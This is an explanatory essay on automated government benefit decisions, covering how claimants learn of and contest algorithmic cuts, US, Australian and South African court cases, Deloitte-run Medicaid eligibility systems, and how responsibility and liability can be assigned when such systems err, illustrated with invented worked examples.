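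In June the health minister, Mark Butler, had announced a three-month review of the tool. Egan (2026) confirmed in *Human oversight not part of IAT review* that it would not cover human oversight. Around the time the Senate passed the bill, the aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised a new mechanism. Ageing Australia has since welcomed planned changes to the law that would support human intervention when a result for either funding level or priority is "clearly incorrect". The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027.

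The Ombudsman wants delegates to have the power to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department noted this recommendation without accepting it and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases.

The proposals would help different people. Under the government's wording, someone with advanced dementia whom the algorithm places at level 1 should get help. Someone who needs level 5 but gets level 4 may not, because an error of one level is rarely clear or exceptional, even though it could mean several fewer hours of care every week. The Senate's bill would help that person. It would allow levels to be raised but not lowered, which protects applicants but would also increase spending, even if assessors' mistakes were too generous as often as they were too harsh.

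The Ombudsman's clinical test seems the best basis for an override, since a delegate can apply it with evidence and an auditor can check its use later. A best-interests test is too loose by itself, because more help is in almost everyone's interests. The case for a narrow rule is stronger for priority categories, since every exception makes someone else wait longer. In either case, the delegate needs enough time to read the file, which will be difficult with more than 100,000 people in the queue.

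Parliament of Australia's *Aged care service delivery*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry, urged the Inspector-General of Aged Care to consider an urgent review of the assessment system. The Senate later set up an inquiry into Support at Home, in November 2025. The terms of reference in the Senate Community Affairs References Committee's *Support at Home Program* do not mention the algorithm, but they cover people's access to services and "any other related matters", and senators used the inquiry to question officials about the override. The Senate gave the committee until 24 November 2026 to report.

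The government has also announced an independent review of the classification and priority algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The review could measure how often the algorithm's result differs from an experienced assessor's judgement, which the trial, the complaints and the Ombudsman's investigation have not shown. Two experienced assessors could separately choose a level for each of 400 randomly selected applicants, without seeing the algorithm's result. If the algorithm differed from an assessor in about 10% of cases, a sample of that size would put the true rate between roughly 7% and 13%. The reviewers would also need to know how often the two assessors disagreed with each other. If they disagreed just as often, an override might mostly replace one defensible level with another. A person most needs the power to change the result in cases where both assessors choose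 the same level and the algorithm chooses a different one.

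## How a claimant learns of, understands and contests a decision

If a reviewer misses an error, the claimant is the next person who might catch it. She often knows things the agency doesn't, such as who lives in her home, but first she has to learn that the agency has made a decision and why. To contest it, she then needs the evidence, enough money or care to get by while she waits, and a hearing before someone who can change the result.

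### When an agency owes someone a hearing

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments after a week's notice. The family could send a written statement to a senior official, but could put its case in person only after the money had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that stopping payments before such a hearing violated the constitutional right to due process, a fair procedure before the government takes away someone's property. The Court regarded welfare as a legal entitlement for people who qualify, so a state could not withdraw it like a favour.

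Under the ruling, an agency that wants to stop welfare payments must first:

- tell the recipient in good time and give detailed reasons
- disclose the evidence against them
- let them speak, present evidence and question opposing witnesses
- provide an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the original decision, relies only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and gives reasons

The hearing has to come before benefits stop because a recipient who wrongly loses welfare may lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone struggling to eat is poorly placed to fight an agency. Justice Black objected in dissent that states would have to keep paying people whom officials had good reason to think ineligible. The majority accepted that states would probably never recover that money, but thought prompt hearings would limit the loss.

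Six years later the Court made the rule more flexible. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the federal government to stop a man's disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need and the decision rested mostly on medical reports. Since then, courts have weighed three factors to decide how much procedure an agency owes someone:

1. how much the person stands to lose
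2. how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much another safeguard would probably help
3. the government's interests, including the cost of that safeguard

Suppose software recommends cutting Rosa's home care from 40 hours a week to 25, and a reviewer approves the cut. She has a lot to lose, because she could fall on her first night alone. The second factor, the risk of a wrong decision, depends on the agency's error rate. In the invented agency, eight reviewers approve 11,520 recommendations a month, and 720 of those, or one in 16, are wrong.

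The value of a safeguard depends on the kind of error. If the tool left out the nights when Ana sits up with her mother, a letter listing what it counted would let Rosa point this out. The letter would cost little, because the program that calculates her hours can also print the factors that lowered them. If the dispute is about how far Rosa can walk, she needs a hearing, which costs more. Neither the letter nor the hearing helps much if every fact is right but the formula is wrong. The Supreme Court designed the *Goldberg* hearing for cases in which an agency had one person's facts wrong or had misapplied a rule to that person, but an automated cut often raises a question about a rule that applies to thousands of people.

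### Two formulas for home care

Arkansas and Idaho both used software to decide how much home care disabled people could get through Medicaid, and claimants in both states sued.

In Arkansas, a nurse used to visit each person and decide how many hours of care they needed. The nurse still visited after January 2016 and asked more than 280 questions, but an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups then put the person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

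Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by lawyers who represented claimants, reports that the state checked the results in May 2016 and found that 47% of people in the programme, about 4,000, had lost hours. The state admitted in court documents that it had lost the data used to set each group's hours. The director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it. In one trial, the state's software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same person.

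Idaho's tool set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded how much help someone needed with tasks such as eating and using the toilet, and the software added or subtracted a dollar amount for each answer. The software started one woman's budget at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments. Anyone with the amounts and the assessor's scores could check this arithmetic.

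The amounts were unreliable. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho found that the state had started with 3,512 people's records, but its software could use only 733 because the rest were wrong or incomplete. The state knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. It had also never counted how many people's budgets were too low, although its staff estimated that the tool gave too little to 10% to 15% of participants (360 to 540 people in a programme of about 3,600).

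### A letter that gives reasons

In April 2024, Nebraska notified Gillian Filyaw that it would end her Medicaid coverage because her "income exceeds standards". According to her complaint, the state had sent identical notices to 22,000 other people. The phrase does not show which earnings the state counted or for which month, so a claimant can't tell whether she is really over the limit or the state has counted wages from a job she has lost. The Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Filyaw v. Corsi* (2025) records that the trial judge still thought the notices probably met the constitutional standard.

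In November 2016, a federal judge ordered Arkansas to explain in plain terms why it was cutting someone's care, with specific references to the formula and the person's health conditions. Idaho's letters gave people a lot of information but did not say which factors had affected their budgets. ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance* quotes a ruling in which the judge said the letter told people only that "several factors may have affected their individual budget".

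The most useful letter would compare the new assessment with the last one. Rosa could respond if the agency told her that she needed help getting out of bed last year, that the assessor recorded this year that she could do it alone, and that this change lowered her care by six hours a week. If her answers are the same and only the formula has changed, the agency should tell her that. Otherwise she may waste her appeal proving that her health has not improved.

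### Access to the evidence and the formula

Idaho first refused to reveal its formula, calling it a trade secret, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an account by the claimants' lawyers. After a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, a second dispute began over the assessment booklet, which a publishing company owned. Participants could look at specific questions and answers but could not copy them, and hearing officers refused to make the state produce the booklet as evidence. Yet the assessor had to copy scores by hand from many pages onto worksheets and add them up, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

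The publisher argued that copying would cost it money and that people who knew the questions would learn to give the answers that brought the largest benefits. The court weighed these harms under the *Mathews* factors and ruled for the claimants, who could not prove a scoring error without the scores. It also thought the state could largely protect the publisher by releasing only the relevant pages, under an order that restricted their use.

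The worry about gaming is stronger for fraud flags than for eligibility formulas. A claimant who knew which answers trigger a flag could avoid giving them. But a flag should only start a check, and if the agency then cuts a benefit, it should rely on evidence it can show her, such as a bank statement. An agency may therefore have good reason to keep the weights of a fraud model from claimants, provided that an auditor or court can examine them. It has much less reason to hide an eligibility formula, because the formula in effect sets the conditions for a benefit, and people are entitled to know them. In home care, the assessor can also check a claimant's answers against medical records, which makes gaming harder.

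Trade secrets are an even weaker excuse, because the agency chose the product and could have refused the supplier's terms. To replace its old assessment tool, Idaho chose the Supports Intensity Scale, whose publisher would not release the user's manual to claimants. A judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

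The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar conflict in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract worth €10 a month. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain clearly and concisely how it had actually used the person's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the result could be.

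If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot give trade secrets priority in every case.

For Rosa, such an explanation might be that she would have received 31 hours if the assessor had recorded that she needs help to get out of bed. She would then know which fact to dispute, but not whether the formula follows the law. Her lawyer would need the formula itself to check that. The GDPR right also covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22, so an agency could refuse the explanation by arguing that a caseworker had made the decision.

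Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. When an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if an official made the decision, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

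Because the EU AI Act's start was delayed, claimants probably cannot rely on its Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The Act also probably does not cover fixed rules like those Arkansas used to sort people into groups. Where the right does apply, an explanation does not provide claimants with income while they appeal.

### Payment during an appeal

Medicaid rules require states to give at least ten days' notice of a cut. If the recipient appeals in time, the state may not reduce the benefit until after the hearing.

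Arkansas broke this rule after it introduced a new assessment in January 2019. The Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022) describes three people who each received 30 to 33 hours of care a week until the state cut or ended it. All three had asked to keep their care until the hearing, but they went without services for two or three months. The state conceded that this had happened and called it a mistake. The claimants alleged that the computer system automatically stopped benefits within ten days of the notice, and that at least 30 people had lost care despite appealing on time. A right to continued payment gives claimants little protection if the software stops payments on a set date and has no record of the appeal.

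Short deadlines and the risk of debt also weaken the right to appeal. Legal Aid of Arkansas told people that they had 30 days to appeal but only ten if they wanted their care to continue, and that they would owe the state for the extra care if they lost. Appeals can take months. If Rosa kept the 15 disputed hours a week for 16 weeks, at $20 an hour, she would risk a debt of $4,800. A cautious person might accept a wrong decision to avoid that risk. If the agency did not reclaim money from people who appealed honestly, it would lose some of what it paid during failed appeals, but the risk of debt would no longer deter people who were right.

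Filyaw did not appeal, and her coverage ended on 1 May 2024. She sued in June, asking the court to restore it until Nebraska sent a proper explanation. The Eighth Circuit refused, over a dissent. The Constitution generally protects states from being sued in federal court over past violations, and the majority decided that any violation had ended when the state sent the defective notice, even though she was still without coverage. The majority also counted it against her that she could have had a hearing but had not asked for one. This is harsh, because her complaint was that the letter didn't give her enough information to decide whether to appeal.

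### A hearing that can change the result

In Idaho, claimants could get a hearing, but the hearing officer could not raise their budget. The officer could only uphold the state's decision on which services to fund or send it back to the manager who had made it.

Before the hearing, a programme manager reviewed the budget informally and could increase it only if the person's "health and safety" required more. The state had not defined that phrase in writing, so the manager used her own judgement, and people who lost got no reasons. She expected documents such as psychological evaluations and medical reports. A coordinator who helped participants said that none of her clients could handle an appeal alone. Nearly 39% of people in the programme had no legal guardian. When lawyers asked what the state did to help someone with no family, guardian or volunteer, the manager said she was not aware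 that it did anything.

The court ordered Idaho to write standards for health and safety, give reasons, and, before confirming a cut, make sure that a competent person had agreed to help the claimant. It also held that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process, a holding that goes beyond the usual requirement of a fair hearing. Part of the evidence was that Idaho had abolished a procedure in which staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The state had therefore removed a check that often changed the result, although the share of all budgets that were too low may have been smaller, since people with low budgets were presumably more likely to ask.

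South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with almost no other means of support. Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online. Automated checks then searched bank accounts and government databases for signs of income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money that the applicant was holding for someone else. The government often treated the results of the checks as final, and unsuccessful applicants could appeal only online.

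Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, while the government estimated that about 18.3 million people belonged to the target group. Other rule changes may have caused some of the fall, so it does not show how many people the checks wrongly excluded. A deposit, like Robodebt's income average, is a reason to ask about a person's income, but it does not prove what that income was. An appeal that gives the applicant no real chance to explain the deposit will probably repeat the error of treating it as proof.

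The think tank Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court, arguing that the system denied people the grant irrationally and arbitrarily. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It also found that the online-only process affected people's rights to equality and to social security. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026. An appeal normally suspends such an order, so a High Court win does not immediately change how officials treat applicants.

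### Errors that nobody appeals

Even a fair and powerful appeal body can correct only the cases that reach it. The invented agency issues 720 wrong decisions a month. If people appeal 5% of them, and 60% of those appeals succeed, the number of corrections is:

720 × 0.05 × 0.60 ≈ 22

The other 698 people are left with a wrong decision. Better hearings would have a limited effect because so few of the errors are appealed. The agency could correct far more errors by checking other files for the same one. Suppose one coding fault caused 360 of the 720 errors.

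| Change | Wrong decisions corrected each month |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Every appeal against a wrong decision succeeds | 36 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 43 |
| After a successful appeal, the agency corrects everyone affected by the coding fault | 371 |

The 5% is an assumption, but low figures are realistic. In Arkansas, about 4,000 people lost hours of care, and about 100 of them (2.5%) went to Legal Aid over a year. Others may have appealed without a lawyer. In Australian aged care, requests for review equalled about 1.2% of assessments. Both figures include people who received correct decisions, so the rate among those with good grounds to appeal may be higher.

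People may not appeal because appealing is hard, though officials sometimes take a lack of appeals as a good sign. In *Goldberg*, New York argued that holding hearings only after payments ended would save time and money, because most people accepted the end of their payments without challenge. The Court quoted a law review article with a better explanation, that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have".

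Agencies also learn too little from the appeals they lose. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four Australian agencies, including Services Australia, whose decisions led to 9,068 tribunal cases in 11 months. Only two of the four had an agency-wide strategy for learning from tribunal decisions. Some agencies left this work mainly to their lawyers, so the staff who made the original decisions might never hear why the tribunal disagreed. The agencies were particularly bad at learning from cases that settled, even though an agency that settles may be admitting that it was wrong.

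In the Robodebt scheme, the tribunal ruled on individual debts, but the Royal Commission found in 2023 that the agencies had no system for reviewing its decisions or noticing what they implied for other cases. A Federal Court judge had said in 2021 that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by following the tribunal's decisions or appealing to a court, which would have settled the law.

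The problem continued after the Royal Commission. In August 2024 a tribunal ruling cast doubt on another method that the Department of Social Services used to calculate debts. The department said in October that it would review the affected debts according to its own reading of the law. An agency that thinks a tribunal is wrong, as tribunals can be, should ask a court to decide, even though the ruling does not bind the agency in other cases. Otherwise the law is applied differently to the person who appealed than to everyone else.

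The Ombudsman recommended that agencies report to senior executives every quarter on how often the tribunal overturned their decisions, what those cases had in common, and how many cases were settled or withdrawn. For automated decisions, the agency should also check after each successful appeal whether the error came from one person's data or from a rule. If a rule was at fault, the agency can usually search its records for everyone the rule affected and correct their cases without waiting for them to appeal.

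When an agency won't do this, claimants can ask a court to rule on the whole system. In January 2017, seven people in Arkansas challenged the rule that had introduced the formula. They said it had cut their care by 43% on average. The state's Supreme Court held that they did not have to finish the agency's appeal process before suing, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018, a judge barred the state from using the formula for anyone.

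That victory was narrow, because the judge had ruled that the state failed to tell the public enough about the formula before adopting it, not that the formula was inaccurate. The state got approval for an emergency rule the same week and kept using the formula, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports. The judge held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned that decision by five votes to two.

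Arkansas replaced the formula in 2019. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the claimants' side, the new system found 30% of people in the programme completely ineligible. After the Eighth Circuit let the *Elder* case proceed, the state settled for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix its appeal process, explain cuts better and keep key statistics. Claimants rarely get money in such cases, but these claimants had sued officials personally, and the court refused to dismiss those claims.

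In Idaho, an early court order restored more than $16 million in assistance, and the state agreed in 2016 to build a new tool. The parties aimed to finish by 2019, and the court later set a deadline of June 2022. In March 2025 the US District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in civil contempt because it still had no new tool, although the judge acknowledged that it had made serious efforts (*K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2025). The ACLU of Idaho reported in November 2025 that the state had yet to introduce a fair system. In the meantime, the settlement lets participants return to the budget they had before the old tool, if that was higher, without having to win an appeal, so it also protects people who would never have filed one.

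## How responsibility can be assigned when a system errs

The courts that ruled against Arkansas and Idaho told each state what to do, but did not have to settle which people had caused the errors. That is often hard to work out, because an official writes the policy, a supplier turns it into code, another agency sends the data, and a caseworker signs the letter. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

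Thompson assigns responsibility by asking whether each official's act or omission helped to cause the result, and whether the official acted freely and knew, or should have known, what would follow. Several people can meet both tests for the same error. Thompson rejects the two usual approaches, which are to blame whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known about, or to blame the organisation as a whole, so that nobody has to answer for what they did themselves.

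### Why blame disperses

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, argued in the 1990s that computers further weaken accountability. She described four barriers to it, all of which appear in disputes over Deloitte, a consulting firm that builds or runs benefit eligibility systems for about half the US states.

- **Many hands.** Teams at several companies may write one program, and the agency's own staff then configure it.
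- **Bugs.** People who regard errors as a natural feature of software stop asking who should have prevented a particular one. A Deloitte spokesperson said that every one of its systems would at some point have had "an issue that needed to be fixed", according to Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* (2024). That is true of almost all software, but it does not excuse leaving a known error in place for a year.
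- **Blaming the computer.** In Texas, a hearing officer gave the state ten days to restore a disabled woman's help with medical costs. It took about five months, and staff kept telling her lawyer that "computer problems" were the cause.
- **Ownership without liability.** Nissenbaum had in mind companies that keep the rights to their software but disclaim liability for the harm it does. In benefits, the state usually owns the system, and the supplier can point to that ownership instead. "They're not Deloitte systems," one of the firm's executives said.

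Even when blame is spread among people at the top of an organization, it may still fall on someone at the bottom. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control. Like the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

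In 2023, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, told Patrick Guyton, a disabled man, that his coverage would soon end. An employee had put him in the wrong category because the usual place on the screen did not show the code that proved he qualified. A senior official testified that the employee should have looked elsewhere in the system. Even if that is true, the person who decides where a code appears has more control over this kind of error than an employee who has to remember that the screen may be wrong.

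Florida relied on its caseworkers' memories in a similar way. In 2022 the state extended Medicaid coverage after pregnancy from two months to twelve, but its Deloitte-run program sometimes still ended coverage at two. Both the state and Deloitte knew this by April 2023. A year later, Deloitte changed the program to display the date the pregnancy had ended, so that caseworkers could add the missing months by hand. When one mother lost coverage, a call centre supervisor told her that the person reviewing her case had not added them. The supervisor also suggested that the mother might avoid another error by not renewing her food aid.

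### Is there a responsibility gap?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a more radical problem, the responsibility gap. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns as it operates may do things that neither its makers nor its users could have foreseen. Matthias concluded that blaming the makers or users would be unjust, and that nobody else is left to blame.

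Most eligibility systems do not fit the description. Tennessee's system, TEDS, applies rules that people wrote, so a programmer can find out why it rejected someone. A fraud model is less predictable, since nobody can say beforehand which honest claimants it will flag. But the agency can measure how often the model is wrong, and it chooses the threshold for flagging. If it knowingly accepts 9,700 wrong flags to get 2,100 right ones, it can't claim that the errors were unforeseeable. The same is true if it uses a language model that it knows will misstate some rules.

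An agency chooses a system, configures it and decides to keep using it, and it may be at fault for one of these decisions but not the others. For example, it might buy a program reasonably, on the evidence available at the time, and then be wrong to keep it through six months of complaints. Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, warns that describing AI as fully autonomous invites "cunning legal arguments" that shift responsibility from developers and users to a machine, which cannot be held accountable.

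A smaller gap may remain when everyone involved acts reasonably but their decisions combine to produce a wrong result. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that an organisation can then be responsible even though none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that such conclusions are "too quick". An agency should therefore examine what each person did before it announces that nobody was to blame. Even if it finds no one to blame, it still has to pay the claimant the money they were entitled to.

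### Explaining, correcting, compensating and punishing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, which mostly concerns who has to pay for harm. When a benefit system errs, it helps to separate four tasks, because different people may be able to do them:

- Explaining takes knowledge of what happened. In Bovens's definition of accountability, the explanation must go to a body that can question and judge it.
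- Correcting takes power over the program and the claimant's file.
- Compensating takes money, and a reason why this party should bear the loss.
- Punishing takes proof of fault, after a fair hearing for the accused.

Of the possible responses to an error, only punishment must always wait for a finding of fault. If an agency delays the others as well, a family may be left without income while lawyers argue about who made the mistake. Fear of punishment can also discourage staff from explaining an error they could easily help correct.

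Repaying what the agency owes is part of correcting the error, since the claimant should already have had that money. Compensation covers further losses the error caused, such as a late fee on the rent. DiJuana Davis, a Tennessee mother of five, lost her TennCare coverage after the state's new system merged her family's records with another family's and sent her letters to the wrong address. She could not have an operation that TennCare had already approved, and restoring her coverage would not make up for the delay.

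### One wrong termination, traced through five roles

Suppose Ana now earns $600 a month and receives a $400 monthly supplement. Her household can earn up to $2,000 a month and still qualify. In February the agency starts taking wages from a new tax authority feed, which has one field for pay this month and another for pay since January. The supplier connects the second field by mistake, so the program treats Ana's total for the year as her monthly income.

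The agency tests the program on January's data, when the monthly figure and the year's total are identical. By April the year's total is $2,400. In early May the program proposes to stop Ana's supplement, and a caseworker approves. Ana loses three payments totaling $1,200 before the supplier repairs the fault at the end of July, and she pays $150 in late fees on her rent.

The system owner, the official who ran the program day to day, had identified the fault on 10 April. An early repair would have cost extra under the contract, so he waited for the regular July update and let the terminations continue.

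| Role | What they controlled | What they knew | Record that would show it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | The launch date and the budget | Nothing about the short test, because the briefing left it out | Briefings to the minister | Explain to parliament and find the money for repayment |
| Agency head | How long to test, and what to tell the minister | Her staff had wanted to test three months of data, but she allowed only one | Test plan and launch approval | Explain the decision, and face discipline if she hid a warning |
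| System owner | Whether to pause terminations and when to order the repair | The cause, from 10 April | Log of known faults and messages to the supplier | Correct every case, and face discipline for letting the losses continue |
| Supplier | The connection between the fields, and its own tests | The tax authority's guide defined both fields | History of changes to the code, and test results | Repair the program free of charge and reimburse the agency |
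| Caseworker | One approval screen that showed only a total | Several totals looked too high, and she had reported this in March | Her report, and a copy of what the screen showed | Describe what she saw, with no penalty |

Suppose 9,000 people wrongly lose payments, 6,000 of them after 10 April. The supplier's mistake contributed to all 9,000 losses, and the system owner's delay contributed to the later 6,000. Those figures add up to more than 9,000 because both parties can be responsible for the same loss. The system owner can't reduce his responsibility by showing that the supplier was careless.

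The shares of the cost do have to add up to the total. Under one simple rule, the supplier would pay for the first 3,000 people and split the cost of the other 6,000 equally with the agency. If the average loss was the same in both groups, the supplier would pay two-thirds of the total.

Blame would shift if the facts were slightly different. If the agency's written instructions had named the wrong field, the supplier would have a good defence, although a competent supplier might have queried them. If the minister had read a warning about the short test and still insisted on the launch date, she would be more responsible than the agency head. If the caseworker had had Ana's payslip on her screen and 20 minutes to read it, she would share responsibility for Ana's loss, but not for the other 8,999 losses.

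### What the Deloitte disputes show about suppliers

*Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions* (Liss and Pradhan, 2024) reports that 25 states had awarded Deloitte contracts for eligibility systems, worth at least $6 billion. Tennessee's contract is worth $1.12 billion over a decade. Deloitte designed and built the state's system, TEDS, and still maintains it. TennCare's director of member services had the final say on the design and still approves every update.

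TEDS began deciding cases in 2019, and one of its errors resembled the one in Ana's case. Michael Hill qualified for Medicaid in a category for adults who became disabled when young. When TennCare moved his records into TEDS, the system put him in a different category that counted more of his income and found that he earned too much, although he would have stayed covered in the correct category.

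In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the Constitution and disability law, although the claimants failed to prove some of their other allegations. TennCare's director had attributed errors to inaccurate data, "worker error, or some other systems defect" (WKMS, 2024). The judge did not accept that this excused TennCare, writing that "TennCare cannot divorce itself from TEDS or its workers" and that their mistakes are ultimately TennCare's own (quoted in Grusin and Edwards, *Case Explainer*, 2024). Grusin and Edwards work for an organisation that represented the claimants.

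This is the right rule for claimants, who cannot know whether a programmer or an official caused an error. But the court did not rule on whether Deloitte had done its job badly, because the firm was not a defendant. The claimants asked for corrected procedures and restored coverage, not damages. The judge found that TennCare had been "lethargic" in repairing faults it knew about, but the case did not decide who should be disciplined for the delay.

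In one Michigan case, nobody has explained what caused the error. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled* describes Marie Noon, a disabled woman who applied for Medicaid in August 2025. The state refused her because its records listed her as not disabled and earning too much. It reversed the refusal in January 2026, after she had paid hundreds of dollars for medicines. Her lawyer believes the system failed to recognise her disability. Deloitte says it found no fault that routinely denies disabled people coverage, and the state says it knows of no systemic problem. Both declined to answer detailed questions about her case. The lawyer's organisation hears of two or three similar refusals a month. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show whether the program, the data or the staff are at fault.

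Deloitte's main defence is that states own these systems, specify them and direct their operation. Evidence about who approved the design in Tennessee supports this. But ownership gives a state little control if only the supplier understands the program. In 2010, Michigan's auditor found that the state could not maintain its system independently because the contractor had not passed on the necessary knowledge. By then the contract, originally worth about $70 million, had grown by $50 million. Michigan says it can now run the system by itself.

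A supplier with many clients may also know things that no single state knows. Deloitte built TEDS from the system it had made for Georgia, including its basic rules, and told Michigan in a bid that the state benefits from expertise "drawn from across the nation". Yet the manager of its Florida project testified that he had no specific knowledge of the tools its teams used to write benefit notices in other states. Similar problems can have different causes because each state has its own rules, but a firm that advertises its national experience should at least warn its other clients when it finds a fault in code they share.

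The way states pay for repairs makes this less likely. A former Colorado official complained of a "perverse reward system" in which the state pays Deloitte to fix problems that Deloitte created. Colorado had a backlog of 57 projects in 2024, which Deloitte estimated would take at least 175,000 hours. Some of these were presumably improvements or updates required by changes in the law, for which a supplier can fairly charge. A contract has to distinguish this work from correcting the supplier's mistakes.

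In January 2024, three advocacy groups tried to hold Deloitte responsible under consumer law. The National Health Law Program's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) asks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate the firm's Medicaid eligibility system in Texas. US law forbids business practices that cause consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. The groups argue that this test fits Medicaid claimants well because they can't choose another system. They also want the FTC to pause the system and make details of its programming public, according to the National Health Law Program's *FTC Complaint Requests Investigation into Deloitte’s Texas Medicaid Eligibility System*.

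Later evidence from Upturn and its partners cites federal auditors, who reported that system errors in Texas had cut off about 100,000 eligible people. That establishes serious harm, but the complaint's claims about Deloitte's conduct are still allegations. Deloitte can also argue that the state, its customer, approved the system and decides when to repair it. Senators have since opened a broader inquiry, and in October 2025 they wrote to four companies that build Medicaid eligibility systems (WUSF, 2025). An inquiry can make suppliers explain their conduct publicly, but it does not compensate people who lost coverage.

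### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement for Ana would make the agency liable without proof of fault. She would only have to show that the decision was wrong and cost her $1,350 in lost payments and late fees. If she had to prove who connected the wrong field, a lawyer would probably cost more than she could win. The agency is also the party that saves money by automating. But taxpayers would bear the cost, so the people who caused the error might not notice it. If the money came out of a fixed benefits budget, other claimants could end up paying. Charging it to the agency's administrative budget and publishing the total would give managers more reason to care about errors.

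Personal liability would apply to the system owner, who let the program stop people's payments for months after he knew it was wrong. But he could not repay 9,000 people, and the threat of ruin might discourage other officials from writing down what they know. Caseworkers could also be blamed for errors they had little control over, because their names are on the decisions. It therefore makes sense to reserve personal penalties for people who had the power to stop a system and either knew it was unlawfully taking benefits or deliberately avoided finding out.

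Supplier liability puts the cost of coding errors on the firm that can prevent them most cheaply. A contract can let the agency recover its losses, but claimants usually can't enforce it because they did not sign it. A statute can give claimants or a regulator a direct claim against the supplier. However, a supplier might have to pay for a bad policy that it coded exactly as instructed, and bidders might raise their prices to cover this risk. Lawmakers could limit the liability to departures from the agency's instructions and to faults that the supplier knew about but did not report.

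Under no-fault compensation, the agency would pay everyone the error affected, without waiting for a claim. For example, it could repay the missing benefit and add $50 for each month of delay. Ana would get $1,350, which happens to match her loss. This would be the quickest way to help most of the 9,000. But an agency could use such payments to avoid explaining what went wrong, and a fixed sum would be far too small for someone who missed an operation. The scheme should therefore require the agency to publish the cause of the error, and should let people with larger losses sue.

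The agency could combine these arrangements by paying fixed sums at once, accepting liability without fault for larger losses, and recovering the supplier's share afterwards. Claimants would then not have to wait for the agency and supplier to settle their dispute. Settling it will still depend on evidence, much of which will be unavailable unless somebody decided to keep it before the error occurred.

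### What has to exist before the error

Each system needs a named owner with the authority to stop it from making adverse decisions. Guidance from the US standards agency, cited in the FTC complaint, recommends assigning responsibility for switching off a system that does not work as intended. The owner also needs a technical way to stop the decisions. When advocates asked Colorado to stop wrongly ending disabled people's long-term care coverage, an official replied that the system could not pause those terminations. About 6,000 people lost Medicaid at the end of February 2024 and roughly 6,000 more a month later. Some may no longer have qualified, but the state had no quick way to protect those who did. An agency should require a pause function in the original contract and test it before launch.

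For every decision, the system should also keep:

- the data it received and where they came from
- the version of the program and the rule that produced the result
- what the caseworker saw, and what she changed

With this audit trail, the agency in Ana's case could search for everyone whose yearly pay the program had read as monthly income. TennCare could not identify the people it had put in the wrong household. It relied on them to appeal or apply again, although the same error could send their letters to someone else's address.

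A separate log should record when anyone reported a fault, how many people it affected, who decided when to repair it, and why. Upturn's account of the Florida trial shows that a year passed before Deloitte changed the program, but not whether the firm or the state chose to wait. Such a log would have settled that question.

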